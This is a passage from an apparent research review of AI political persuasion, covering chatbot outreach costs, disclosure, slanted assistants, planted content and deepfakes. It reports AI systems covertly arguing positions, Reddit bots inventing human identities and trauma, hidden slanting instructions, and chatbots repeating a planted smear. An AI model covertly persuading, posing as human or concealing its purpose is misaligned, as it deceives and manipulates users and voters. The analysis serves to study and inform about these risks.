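| Video ad at Google's prices | $5–16 | $48–74 |
| Video ad keeps 14% of its survey effect | $7 | $48–74 |
| Chatbot keeps half of its survey effect | $100 | $96–147 |

The large discount for video is probably close to right. Hewitt and colleagues arrived at a similar ratio, and a price of $7 per vote is hard to believe when estimates for television are near $200. Counting the chatbot's effect in full is harder to defend. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people on Prolific may be easier to persuade or more willing to engage than the typical American, and they saw signs of this when they compared their transcripts with those of people who came through Meta. The $53 figure also includes everyone who wrote to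 the chatbot even once. Counting only those who wrote twice raises it to about $73.

A "persuaded voter" in these calculations is someone who has changed their mind about a policy. A campaign for a candidate would pay more per vote, perhaps several times more, whether it used the AI or the video ad.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are harder to scale than ads. This is clearly true on Prolific, which has about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. The case is weaker for Meta, where they estimate that showing the $1 offer to 130 million adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters, against 21,000 for a month-long YouTube campaign that reached 42 million. That is about 440 persuaded voters per million people who see the chatbot ad and 500 per million who see the video. The video reaches everyone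 but loses 99% of its effect. Only about 1% of people who see the chatbot ad talk to the chatbot, and the estimate assumes that it keeps its effect on them.

The Meta projection may be too high, because the test covered only 8,253 people and a university ran the ads. Chen and colleagues note that universities tend to get higher survey response rates than other sponsors. A party or an unknown political group might do considerably worse.

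### Objections to AI outreach

People might also not engage because they object to campaigns using AI to persuade. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered highly important. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

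In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable and less beneficial than the human, and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. Openly persuasive contact carried a similar penalty, whether it came from a chatbot or a human.

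The AI penalty did not extend to the sixth outcome, willingness to take part. Persuasive intent reduced willingness in the UK but not clearly in the US. People may therefore dislike AI outreach but be almost as likely to answer it as they would a human. However, respondents were only imagining the contact, and someone who says they would talk to a chatbot about abortion may still delete its text message.

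A chatbot's message may lower later reply rates for all campaigns if it annoys voters into avoiding campaigns in general. Each campaign bears only part of this harm, so each will probably send more of these messages than would be good for all of them together.

### Telling people what the AI is for

California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reports. The EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since 2 August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by the same two researchers, tested whether telling people this changes a chatbot's effect. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with a version of GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policy issues.

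| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no difference, probably because at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI even without it. Revealing the purpose halved the effect. It also made people rate the conversation as more manipulative, argue back more and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

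That disclosure was harsher than any a campaign would volunteer. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, and people may have reacted more to the secrecy than to the persuasion attempt. In the 2024 US election experiment, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and some were still persuaded. A chatbot that openly says it works for a candidate might lose much less than half its effect.

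A general warning can have about as much effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning of a few sentences, which told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points without the warning, and the warning cut that change by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection, and general trust in AI hardly changed.

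The first experiment covered housing policy and used GPT-4.1, and the second covered 15 political questions and used Grok 4.5. The warning's proportional effect did not differ detectably between topics. But everyone read the warning just before the conversation. A warning that voters saw months earlier, in a school lesson or a news story, would probably have less effect, and Orchinik and Rand did not test how long the protection lasts.

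In the texting example, a warning this effective would reduce 128 votes to about 66. If it also made a quarter fewer people reply, the total would fall to 50. There is little evidence on whether warnings reduce replies. In the disclosure experiment, which required at least two rounds of messages, people who knew the chatbot's purpose wrote slightly more than the others, perhaps because they wanted to argue. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people without a warning failed to finish, compared with 10.3% of those who read the general warning and 11.6% of those also told which side the AI would take. These differences could be due to chance, and paid participants have a reason to stay that voters don't.

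The company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, Convos, says that some people reply more when they know they are texting with an AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. This is an anecdote from a company with a product to sell, but it could be true, because some people may find it easier to ask a machine a basic question about a court election than to ask a campaign worker. A campaign could test this cheaply by randomly varying whether its first text says that it comes from an AI.

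### Covert AI on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it, so persuaders there don't have to find an audience. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its writer a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a field experiment on this forum without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release. The comments came from 33 accounts across 1,515 discussions. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model chose one in a tournament, and the account published it after a random delay. In some cases, models also guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts to tailor the reply to them.

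The accounts passed as people. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, ranging from professions to trauma. Three quarters of the comments cited outside sources such as laws or research. Compared with human replies on the forum, the AI's comments relied more on outside sources and disagreed with users more.

Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Accounts posted 46 comments on average, so if those totals are typical, users awarded a delta for every four to eight comments. That would be a high success rate, but the conditions were very favourable. The users had asked for counter-arguments, didn't know that an AI was writing them, and had no warning about its purpose. A delta is also partly a public courtesy, not just a report of a changed mind. The released comments aren't labelled with the model or method that produced them, so they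 can't be used to tell whether personalisation helped.

The experiment was a serious breach of research ethics. The users had agreed to argue with other people, but nobody asked for their consent to a study in which a model could profile them and invent a life story to persuade them. At least some of the models were instructed to disregard ethical implications. The researchers told the moderators only on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and users learned of it on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper was withdrawn.

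A campaign or foreign government with fewer scruples could do the same, and might be tempted to, because people who don't know they are talking to an AI won't be reluctant to do so. Secrecy would help less once a conversation had started. In the first survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI. The disclosure experiment suggests that hiding the purpose of a conversation helps a persuader more than hiding the use of AI. But few people go online to ask for arguments against their political views, so a covert operation elsewhere would still have to draw people into a discussion.

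### What could raise take-up

The simplest way to get people to talk to the AI is to pay them. The $1 offer on Meta produced nearly four times as many conversations per dollar of advertising as the unpaid invitation. But the payments used up most of the savings, so the total cost per conversation fell by only 28%. Larger payments might attract more people, but some would come for the money and type whatever ended the conversation soonest.

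A campaign can also make replying easier or more useful. NPR reports that Convos advises its clients to replace long political texts with one sentence containing an introduction and a question. People may also reply more when they have something to ask. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that Defend Our Courts turned to the chatbot after finding that most Wisconsin residents were still unsure how to vote less than two months before the election. But about 99% of the people it texted did not respond, so being unsure about a race is not enough to make most people reply.

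A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents that call voters and try to persuade them are on the horizon. People have to decide right away whether to answer a call, and those who pick up might listen for a minute out of politeness, which they wouldn't do for a text. But after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, US regulators ruled that AI-generated voice calls are illegal without the recipient's prior consent. Campaigns would therefore still need people to opt in, and those who do are likely to be supporters already.

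If more campaigns use persuasive AI, a smaller share of people could engage with it. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. Jessica Alter, who chairs a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. A voter in Cleveland described getting up to five political texts a day and feeling "super, super annoyed".

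All these methods are attempts to draw people into a conversation they were not looking for. Take-up could be far higher when people are already talking to an AI for their own reasons and politics comes up.

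## Political influence through AI assistants people already use

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, but assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot already have users. About half of US adults use chatbots (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*), and they usually start the conversation themselves. Anyone who could slant these assistants' answers would avoid the stages at which campaigns lose most of their audience.

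### One answer instead of a crowded feed

On social media, a voter may see a post about a candidate's tax plan among dozens of others, including some from the other side. If the voter asks an assistant about the plan instead, they get a single answer, probably read it, and see no reply from the rival campaign next to it. The share reached and take-up in the accounting formula are both close to one for people who ask.

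Search engines increasingly work like AI assistants. About 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to Eddy (2026) in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) analyzed data from March 2025 and found that Google users who saw a summary were less likely to click on links to other websites. People may now read only the summary in cases where they would once have visited several sources.

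Users may also resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. They might argue back more on a political issue such as abortion.

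An assistant doesn't have to compete for users' attention during a conversation, but this doesn't help when they have already heard the arguments or made up their minds. Users also hear from the other side elsewhere, so the assistant faces competition again once the conversation ends.

### How many people ask about politics

In an October 2026 Pew survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they used chatbots for information about the midterms. That is about 21 million people, or roughly one in six chatbot users. Van Green reports that most of them had asked about candidates or issues, and that checking facts was another main use.

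This figure probably misses some political influence, because a person who asks why rents are rising may not think of the answer as election information, even if it blames one party's policies. Bode and Groome report that 5–18% of queries were political in two collections of conversations, one from Grok and one donated by ChatGPT users. Those users may be unusual, but the range suggests that politics comes up fairly often.

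The share of Americans who get news from chatbots has risen since 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Of those who ever get news this way, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many users have reason to doubt what they read.

### The eight-week field experiment

Researchers choose the topic in most experiments on AI persuasion, whereas ordinary users choose their own and usually want help with something other than politics.

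Joshua Kalla, a co-author of both the review of campaign contact and the chatbot experiments by Chen and colleagues, tested what happens when an AI argues its case only if the topic comes up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla preregistered the experiment, putting its plan on record in advance, which leaves less room to pick out favourable results afterwards.

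The single overt conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 21 percentage points for the overt conversation and 1 for the covert persuasion.

The overt result is close to the 20.3 points by which Chen and colleagues' chatbots moved opinion on tuition fees. These participants were therefore not unusually hard to persuade, which makes the covert result more informative.

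The covert effect may well be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. That would put the covert effect between roughly −0.05 and 0.12, at most a third of the overt effect. Adjusting for participants' earlier opinions would narrow the range, though probably not enough to exclude zero.

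#### Weak arguments or few openings

The covert chatbot could have failed because its arguments were weak or because it seldom had the chance to make them. In the second case, the average effect could be tiny even if the arguments had a larger effect on the people who heard them, as with campaign texts that few people read.

| Share of users who raised the topic | Implied effect on each of them, in standard deviations | Compared with the overt conversation |
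|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |

If only a tenth of users raised the topic, covert argument would be nearly as persuasive as overt argument for those who heard it. A low share is plausible, because one economic policy is a small part of what people discuss with an assistant. If users ask five questions a day, a tenth of them are political, and one in 50 of those concerns this policy, the topic would come up about 0.6 times per user in eight weeks on average. More than half of users would never mention it.

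Other experiments suggest that concealment by itself reduces persuasion, but by much less than the tenfold gap. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products. 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product when they knew about the promotion and saw a "Sponsored" label, compared with 40.7% when the model was instructed to hide its intent, presumably because it couldn't push as hard without appearing to sell.

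*Just the Facts* (2026) found even less difference in conversations about conspiracy theories. A model that provided relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade reduced belief by 11.6 points. When participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points. Neither result differed detectably from that of the standard conversation. Halving the number of words also made no clear difference, but telling the AI to argue without facts or reasoning made it much less effective. In all of these conversations, however, the AI could stay on the subject throughout. An assistant helping someone with a household budget might manage only a sentence or two about economic policy before the user noticed.

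Timing may explain another part of the gap. The overt conversation came at the end of the experiment, while the effects of some covert arguments had weeks to fade. In the levers study, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. The same decay would reduce the overt effect here from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is still four times the covert effect.

### How far the result extends

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. The evidence supports this well for one policy in ordinary use. On this evidence, multiplying the survey effect by the number of chatbot users would overestimate the change in opinion at least tenfold, and about twentyfold on the yes-or-no question.

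A tiny average effect could still matter for an assistant with a huge audience. One percent of US adults who use chatbots is about 1.3 million people. Persuading that many voters with YouTube ads would cost a campaign about $130 million, at the published estimate of $100 per persuaded voter. This comparison assumes that every assistant slants its answers in the same direction and that the real effect is as large as the estimate. A company with a fifth of the users would change about 270,000 people's minds on the policy, and far fewer votes.

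Longer exposure might increase the effect, depending on whether each month's effect fades completely. If 40% of it survives each following month, two years of covert argument would produce a shift of only about 0.04 standard deviations, because old effects would fade almost as fast as new ones were added. If a seventh of each month's effect, the share left at Hackenburg and colleagues' longest follow-up, never faded, the total would be about 0.11. Both calculations assume that the chatbot keeps producing new arguments.

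The experiment covered one policy, but an assistant could slant its answers on many. Suppose it shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on each of 20 issues, all in the same political direction. If people's positions on any two issues correlate at 0.2, the standard deviation of their average position is about half that of their position on one issue, so the average would shift by about 0.07 of its own standard deviation, which is still small. The shift could be larger if slanted answers on different subjects reinforced each other, for example by repeatedly presenting one party as incompetent, but no experiment has tested that.

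### When users ask for advice

An assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence a user who asks it whom to vote for. Few people ask, but McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots do recommend candidates. The people who ask are probably less committed than average, and in a race for county judge they may have no opinion to overcome.

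Advice can also change what people do without changing what they think, so a study of attitudes could miss its effect. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026, *What Would Jeeves Do?*) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some of them to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations for inflation stayed largely the same.

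Nobody instructed that assistant to reduce spending, yet it gave many people similar advice. An assistant that similarly favored incumbents or moderates could shift votes without anyone intending it. Suppose 2% of voters in a local race with 20,000 votes ask for a recommendation and a quarter of them follow it. If half of those who follow it would otherwise have voted for the other candidate, the assistant changes 50 votes and moves the margin by 100. That could decide a close school board election, but it would rarely decide a larger one.

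The marginal impact of an assistant's voting advice would be smaller than its total impact, because people without an assistant might follow a newspaper endorsement, a party's leaflet or a well-informed friend instead. But one assistant could give millions of people the same recommendation, while their friends would recommend different candidates.

#### Mistakes about voting

Most political questions people ask chatbots are about facts, and wrong answers about how to vote could affect turnout. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, evaluated 2,400 prompts and answers from six widely used models. Among answers to ordinary questions in English, 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November.

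Most of these failures were less serious than a wrong date. About 16% of English answers were incomplete or unclear, 6% were inaccurate, and another 6% were outdated. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found that factual errors by ChatGPT and Google's AI fell from 7–8% in late 2025 to zero in early 2026, although many answers still left out information voters needed. The two tests used different questions and models, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether assistants got worse later in the year.

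In the Institute's test, 55% of Spanish answers were inaccurate or incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered fully and correctly 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, but Muse Spark fell from 61% to below 40%. If Spanish speakers in a district favour one party, such errors could unintentionally hurt that party. However, the tests didn't follow users to see whether anyone failed to vote.

### Politically slanted models

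A company can slant an assistant through its training or through hidden instructions added to every conversation. Most of the evidence that this could change minds comes from models given one-sided instructions, such as the chatbots that promoted candidates or conspiracy theories.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants whose AI promoted a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than did participants whose AI argued against one, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. This may be because the AI was agreeing with a suspicion they already at least partly held. If so, a slanted assistant would be most popular with people who lean the same way, and it could do little to change their views.

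An assistant may be able to persuade people without being told to. In *Just the Facts*, the version of the AI that had no instruction to persuade was about as effective as the others, so choosing which facts to present might be enough. But the facts in that study counted against the conspiracy theories, and GPT-4o was much worse at promoting such theories when it had to be accurate. A company that wants to slant answers without inventing anything would probably have more success on taxation or immigration, where each side has plenty of accurate facts to choose from.

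Kalla's result is the best evidence against large effects from a covert slant in everyday use. The risk of being caught is also a commercial obstacle, because an assistant with tens of millions of users also answers journalists, researchers and rival companies. They could fairly easily find a slant strong enough to matter by asking several assistants the same questions. The slant would be harder to find if the assistant applied it only to certain users, such as undecided voters in a few states, or only in the last days of a campaign.

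Competition between assistants could also limit the effect on election results. If one assistant favours the left and another the right, their effects may partly cancel out across the electorate. Users might then choose the assistant they agree with, which would mainly strengthen opinions they already had. A single dominant assistant would be a greater risk, as would several assistants with the same slant because of similar training data.

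### State control of assistants

A government can require every AI company in its market to follow the same political line, so users who switch assistants get the same answers. It could control the training data, the instructions that govern answers, or which foreign models people may use. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that this kind of influence will be one of AI's greatest effects on politics, because states that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

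This argument is based on how the technology works and includes no measurements of how much state-shaped assistants change opinion. Existing experiments are a poor guide to the size of that effect. Kalla's chatbot had to add arguments to conversations about something else, but a government could also have an assistant leave information out. If a student asks about a protest and the assistant politely changes the subject, the student hears no persuasive message but may never learn that the protest took place. Comparing the student's opinions before and after the conversation would show no change.

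The marginal impact of AI assistants depends on what people could find out before. Where the state already controls television, newspapers and search engines, citizens have heard its account many times, and an assistant that repeats it may persuade few of them. Hungarians heard the governing party's messages constantly in 2026 and still voted it out. But where people have used search engines to find independent reporting, an assistant that replaces those searches could remove one of their few sources of other views.

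A state-shaped assistant may also have an advantage over state television, because people could see a newsreader as a government employee but treat an assistant that fixes their code and helps with their homework as neutral. It is just as possible that citizens who distrust the government will distrust the assistant too, or use it for code and get political information elsewhere. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some people in such a country access to a foreign assistant for several months, then comparing their knowledge and beliefs with those of a control group. The study might endanger participants, which is one reason to expect little good evidence soon.

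### Planting content for chatbots to repeat

People who don't control an assistant can try to influence the material it reads. Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a new page can affect an answer within hours.

Ordinary campaigns already try to influence what chatbots say about their candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize" over these answers. Haines leads a team that built a system for this purpose and so has an interest in presenting it as valuable. The claim is most believable for first-time candidates, whose own websites may be almost the only source of information about them. A senator with thousands of news stories has much less control. Campaigns have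 also spent years trying to rank higher in search results, so much of this influence existed before chatbots.

Covert operations can benefit from the same mechanism. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

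The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of such conduct. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. The month before, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' article, it isn't clear that the group was aiming at chatbots. The group may simply have benefited when they picked up the story before reliable reports were available.

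The damage from such an answer may depend more on who sees it than on how many people do. People who doubt the video have more reason to check it than people who believe it, and those who ask an assistant may get what looks like confirmation. A voter who asked Gemini that morning was probably still open to the truth, so an accurate answer could have stopped them from believing the false story.

Tests on settled questions are more reassuring. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's evaluation, 91% of English answers refuted the false or loaded assumptions in leading questions, and only about 1% supported them. The figures for Spanish were 89% and 2%. But those questions covered familiar subjects with plenty of reliable material, such as voting by noncitizens, whereas the Talarico claim was less than a day old. An assistant can therefore do well on such a test and still repeat a new falsehood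 in the hours when it spreads fastest.

There is little sign so far that planted content has changed votes on a large scale. Talarico won, and nobody outside the companies knows how many people asked about the accusation. If one in a hundred of the video's 850,000 viewers had asked, about 8,500 people would have seen an answer. More would have asked if news coverage had spread the accusation further, but that coverage would also have given the chatbots something accurate to cite. Google and Microsoft could use their logs to measure how often their assistants repeated the claim and how quickly the answers improved.

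## Harms of saturation that do not depend on changing opinions

A flood of synthetic content might be harmful even if it persuades nobody. It could crowd out genuine information, make people doubt things that are true, and let the guilty dismiss real evidence as fake. For example, the fabricated accusation against James Talarico didn't stop him from winning, but it could still have done damage. Some people who looked for the truth the next morning got false answers from chatbots, and a future candidate caught misbehaving on a real recording can cite the episode and claim the recording was AI-generated.

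Persuasion experiments are badly suited to detecting these harms because they measure whether people move towards a message's position. Someone who gives up on finding out what happened in a scandal hasn't moved towards anyone's position.

### Crowding out genuine information

Governments were flooding the internet with content long before generative AI. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts treats flooding as a form of censorship, alongside fear (threatening people who share something) and friction (making information slower or more expensive to find). She argues that censorship in China can be very effective even when people could easily get around it.

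In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts explains why governments have moved towards friction and flooding. Fear can backfire because people resent being told what not to share, and it stops citizens from voicing grievances that the government might want to address. Roberts says in Farrell's *China is weaponizing online distraction* that friction and flooding send people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious.

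Flooding a feed with posts can keep people from seeing information without changing their opinions. If a hundred cheerful posts about a festival push a report of a protest off the first screen, readers who don't scroll further won't see it. AI makes such posts cheaper to write.

How much genuine information people lose depends on how they find it. Suppose a flood of AI-generated content reduces the share of genuine items in a social media feed from half to a tenth, while familiar news outlets still publish only genuine ones. Someone who reads ten items about a subject in the feed would see one genuine item on average, down from five. Someone who reads ten from the news outlets would still see ten.

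| Where the ten items come from | Genuine items read before | Genuine items read after |
|---|---|---|
| All from the feed | 5 | 1 |
| Five from familiar outlets, five from the feed | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Eight from familiar outlets, two from the feed | 9 | 8.2 |

Simon and Altay think most people are close to the last row, so they doubt that flooding changes much. They argue that people still often turn to mainstream media despite low trust in it, citing international surveys including the 2025 Digital News Report, which covered more than 92,000 people in 46 markets. These outlets would risk losing their audience if a competitor caught them using AI to mislead. The same incentive applies to influencers such as HugoDécrypte, the largest news influencer in France, whose coverage Simon and Altay consider high-quality. They add that the spread of AI content may even increase demand for authentic reporting.

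This reply is fairly convincing for national news in a democracy. It is weaker where a government has closed or blocked familiar outlets, because that pushes people towards the case in the first row. It is also weak for a school board election that no outlet covers. Hungary's governing party flooded social media in 2026 and still lost, but voters there could hear directly from the opposition.

Nobody seems to have measured how much genuine news people miss because of synthetic content, so this harm is still a prediction. The evidence that AI answers replace visits to news sites is better. Lieb found that Google users click on fewer links when they see a summary, which could leave outlets with less money for reporting. However, Simon and Altay point out that chatbots may be more accurate than some of the sources they replace.

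AI probably adds least to flooding by large states, which could already pay people to write posts. It could add more to flooding by a small group that wants to bury an embarrassing story in one town.

### Why a viewer may doubt real videos

Suppose viewers accept 90% of real videos and 30% of fake ones as genuine. If 50 out of 1,000 videos are fake, viewers accept 855 real videos and 15 fakes, so 98.3% of the videos they accept are real. If 500 are fake, they accept 450 real videos and 150 fakes, and that share falls to 75%.

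| Share of videos that are fake | Accepted videos that are real | Rejected videos that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 92.3% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 12.5% |

Every row assumes that viewers are equally good at spotting fakes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, gives some support for this assumption. In five experiments with 2,215 people, the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well participants distinguished real political speeches from fabricated ones.

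Viewers can't tell which of the videos they accept are fake, so they have to doubt the real ones too. A viewer who thinks acting on a fake is four times as bad as ignoring a real video would reasonably act only on videos that are more than 80% likely to be real. When 5% of videos are fake, this viewer acts on every video that looks genuine. Once more than about 43% are fake, the viewer ignores even those that look genuine. This is reasonable for each viewer, but when half the videos are fake, 450 of every 1,000 videos are real and look genuine yet have no effect.

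The actual share of fakes seems much lower than that. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classified 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, and harmful ones received only 0.1% of views on X. But viewers' doubts depend on how common they believe fakes are. If 5% of videos are fake but a viewer thinks half are, the viewer would ignore 855 real videos to avoid 15 fakes.

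The share of fakes also depends on the source. A sensible viewer could assume that one in a thousand BBC videos is fake and that half of the videos from unknown accounts are. Simon and Altay's reply therefore works for established broadcasters, but not for a bystander who films police violence and has no reputation for viewers to rely on.

### Warnings about fakes and belief in true news

Experiments confirm that people can become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow showed 1,396 Americans a video of a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The video was either a real recording of an actor or a deepfake, and only some participants were warned that computers can now fake such videos. Among those who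 saw the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24.2% to 35.4%. The warning also made people who saw the real recording more likely to think it was fake.

In a second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose. The warning again made people more likely to think the clip was fake and affected which position they believed Romney held. The researchers chose the clip because it would surprise viewers, so the warning might have less effect on an ordinary speech.

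Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found a similar but smaller effect with news stories. In November 2023, 897 Canadians judged four true stories and four false ones made with AI. Some first watched a two-minute video about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. The video raised the odds of calling a story false by 16%, or about four percentage points if people would otherwise have called half the stories false. The effect did not differ detectably between true and false stories. A second analysis found no significant difference between the groups in people's general tendency to call news false, so the result is not very secure.

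Even a small increase in suspicion can do more harm than good when most content is real. If 5% of videos are fake and viewers become four percentage points more likely to reject any video, real or fake, then for every 1,000 videos they will reject two more fakes and 38 more real ones.

This problem also arises without AI. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions generally reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones, although the effects in Hong Kong were mostly insignificant.

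Better teaching might help people spot deepfakes without making them distrust real videos. In an article in The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. But people who call everything fake also catch more fakes, so this result is reassuring only if people remain as likely to believe real videos.

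Most of these experiments measure the effect of hearing about fakes, and people can hear a lot about fakes without seeing many. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment that tested the effect of seeing one. People who saw a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. Participants saw only one short video, and the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted.

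False suspicion can also hurt innocent people. Ternovski and colleagues describe how Pennsylvania police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on his "naked eye", and video forensics experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is one of these harms because it prevents a change of opinion. A real scandal should lower support for a politician, but a false claim that the story is fake can protect that support.

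Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In making this claim, the politician either stressed that it is hard to know what is true any more or blamed political opponents. The table shows how much each version of the claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

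| False claim | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be sure what is true | 0.17 | No clear effect in either experiment |
| Opponents are behind the story | 0.21 | 0.14 in one experiment, no clear effect in the other |

When a scandal is reported in text, a politician's claim that the story is fake has a substantial effect for a single statement. In the first experiment, 44% of people said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32–34% when the politician claimed the story was fake. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

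The claims mostly failed against video evidence, but that may change. The latest of these experiments took place in November 2022, before AI could make videos as realistic as today's. It produced the only success against video, and by then the proportion of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. However, it also took place just after the midterm elections, when blaming opponents may have worked unusually well, and the claim that nobody can know what is true still failed.

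*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the result of an inference, in which people judge whether a video is fake partly by how common they believe fakes to be. In the earlier example, a viewer who accepts a real video still sees a 1.7% chance that it is fake when 5% of videos are fake, and a 25% chance when half are. A politician can exploit that doubt by falsely claiming that a real video is fake.

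#### What fakes add to an ordinary lie

Politicians could always deny things, so AI adds less than the whole liar's dividend. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. The claim gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from lying rather than from the existence of fakes, though the experiment can't rule out that fakes have made plain denials more believable too.

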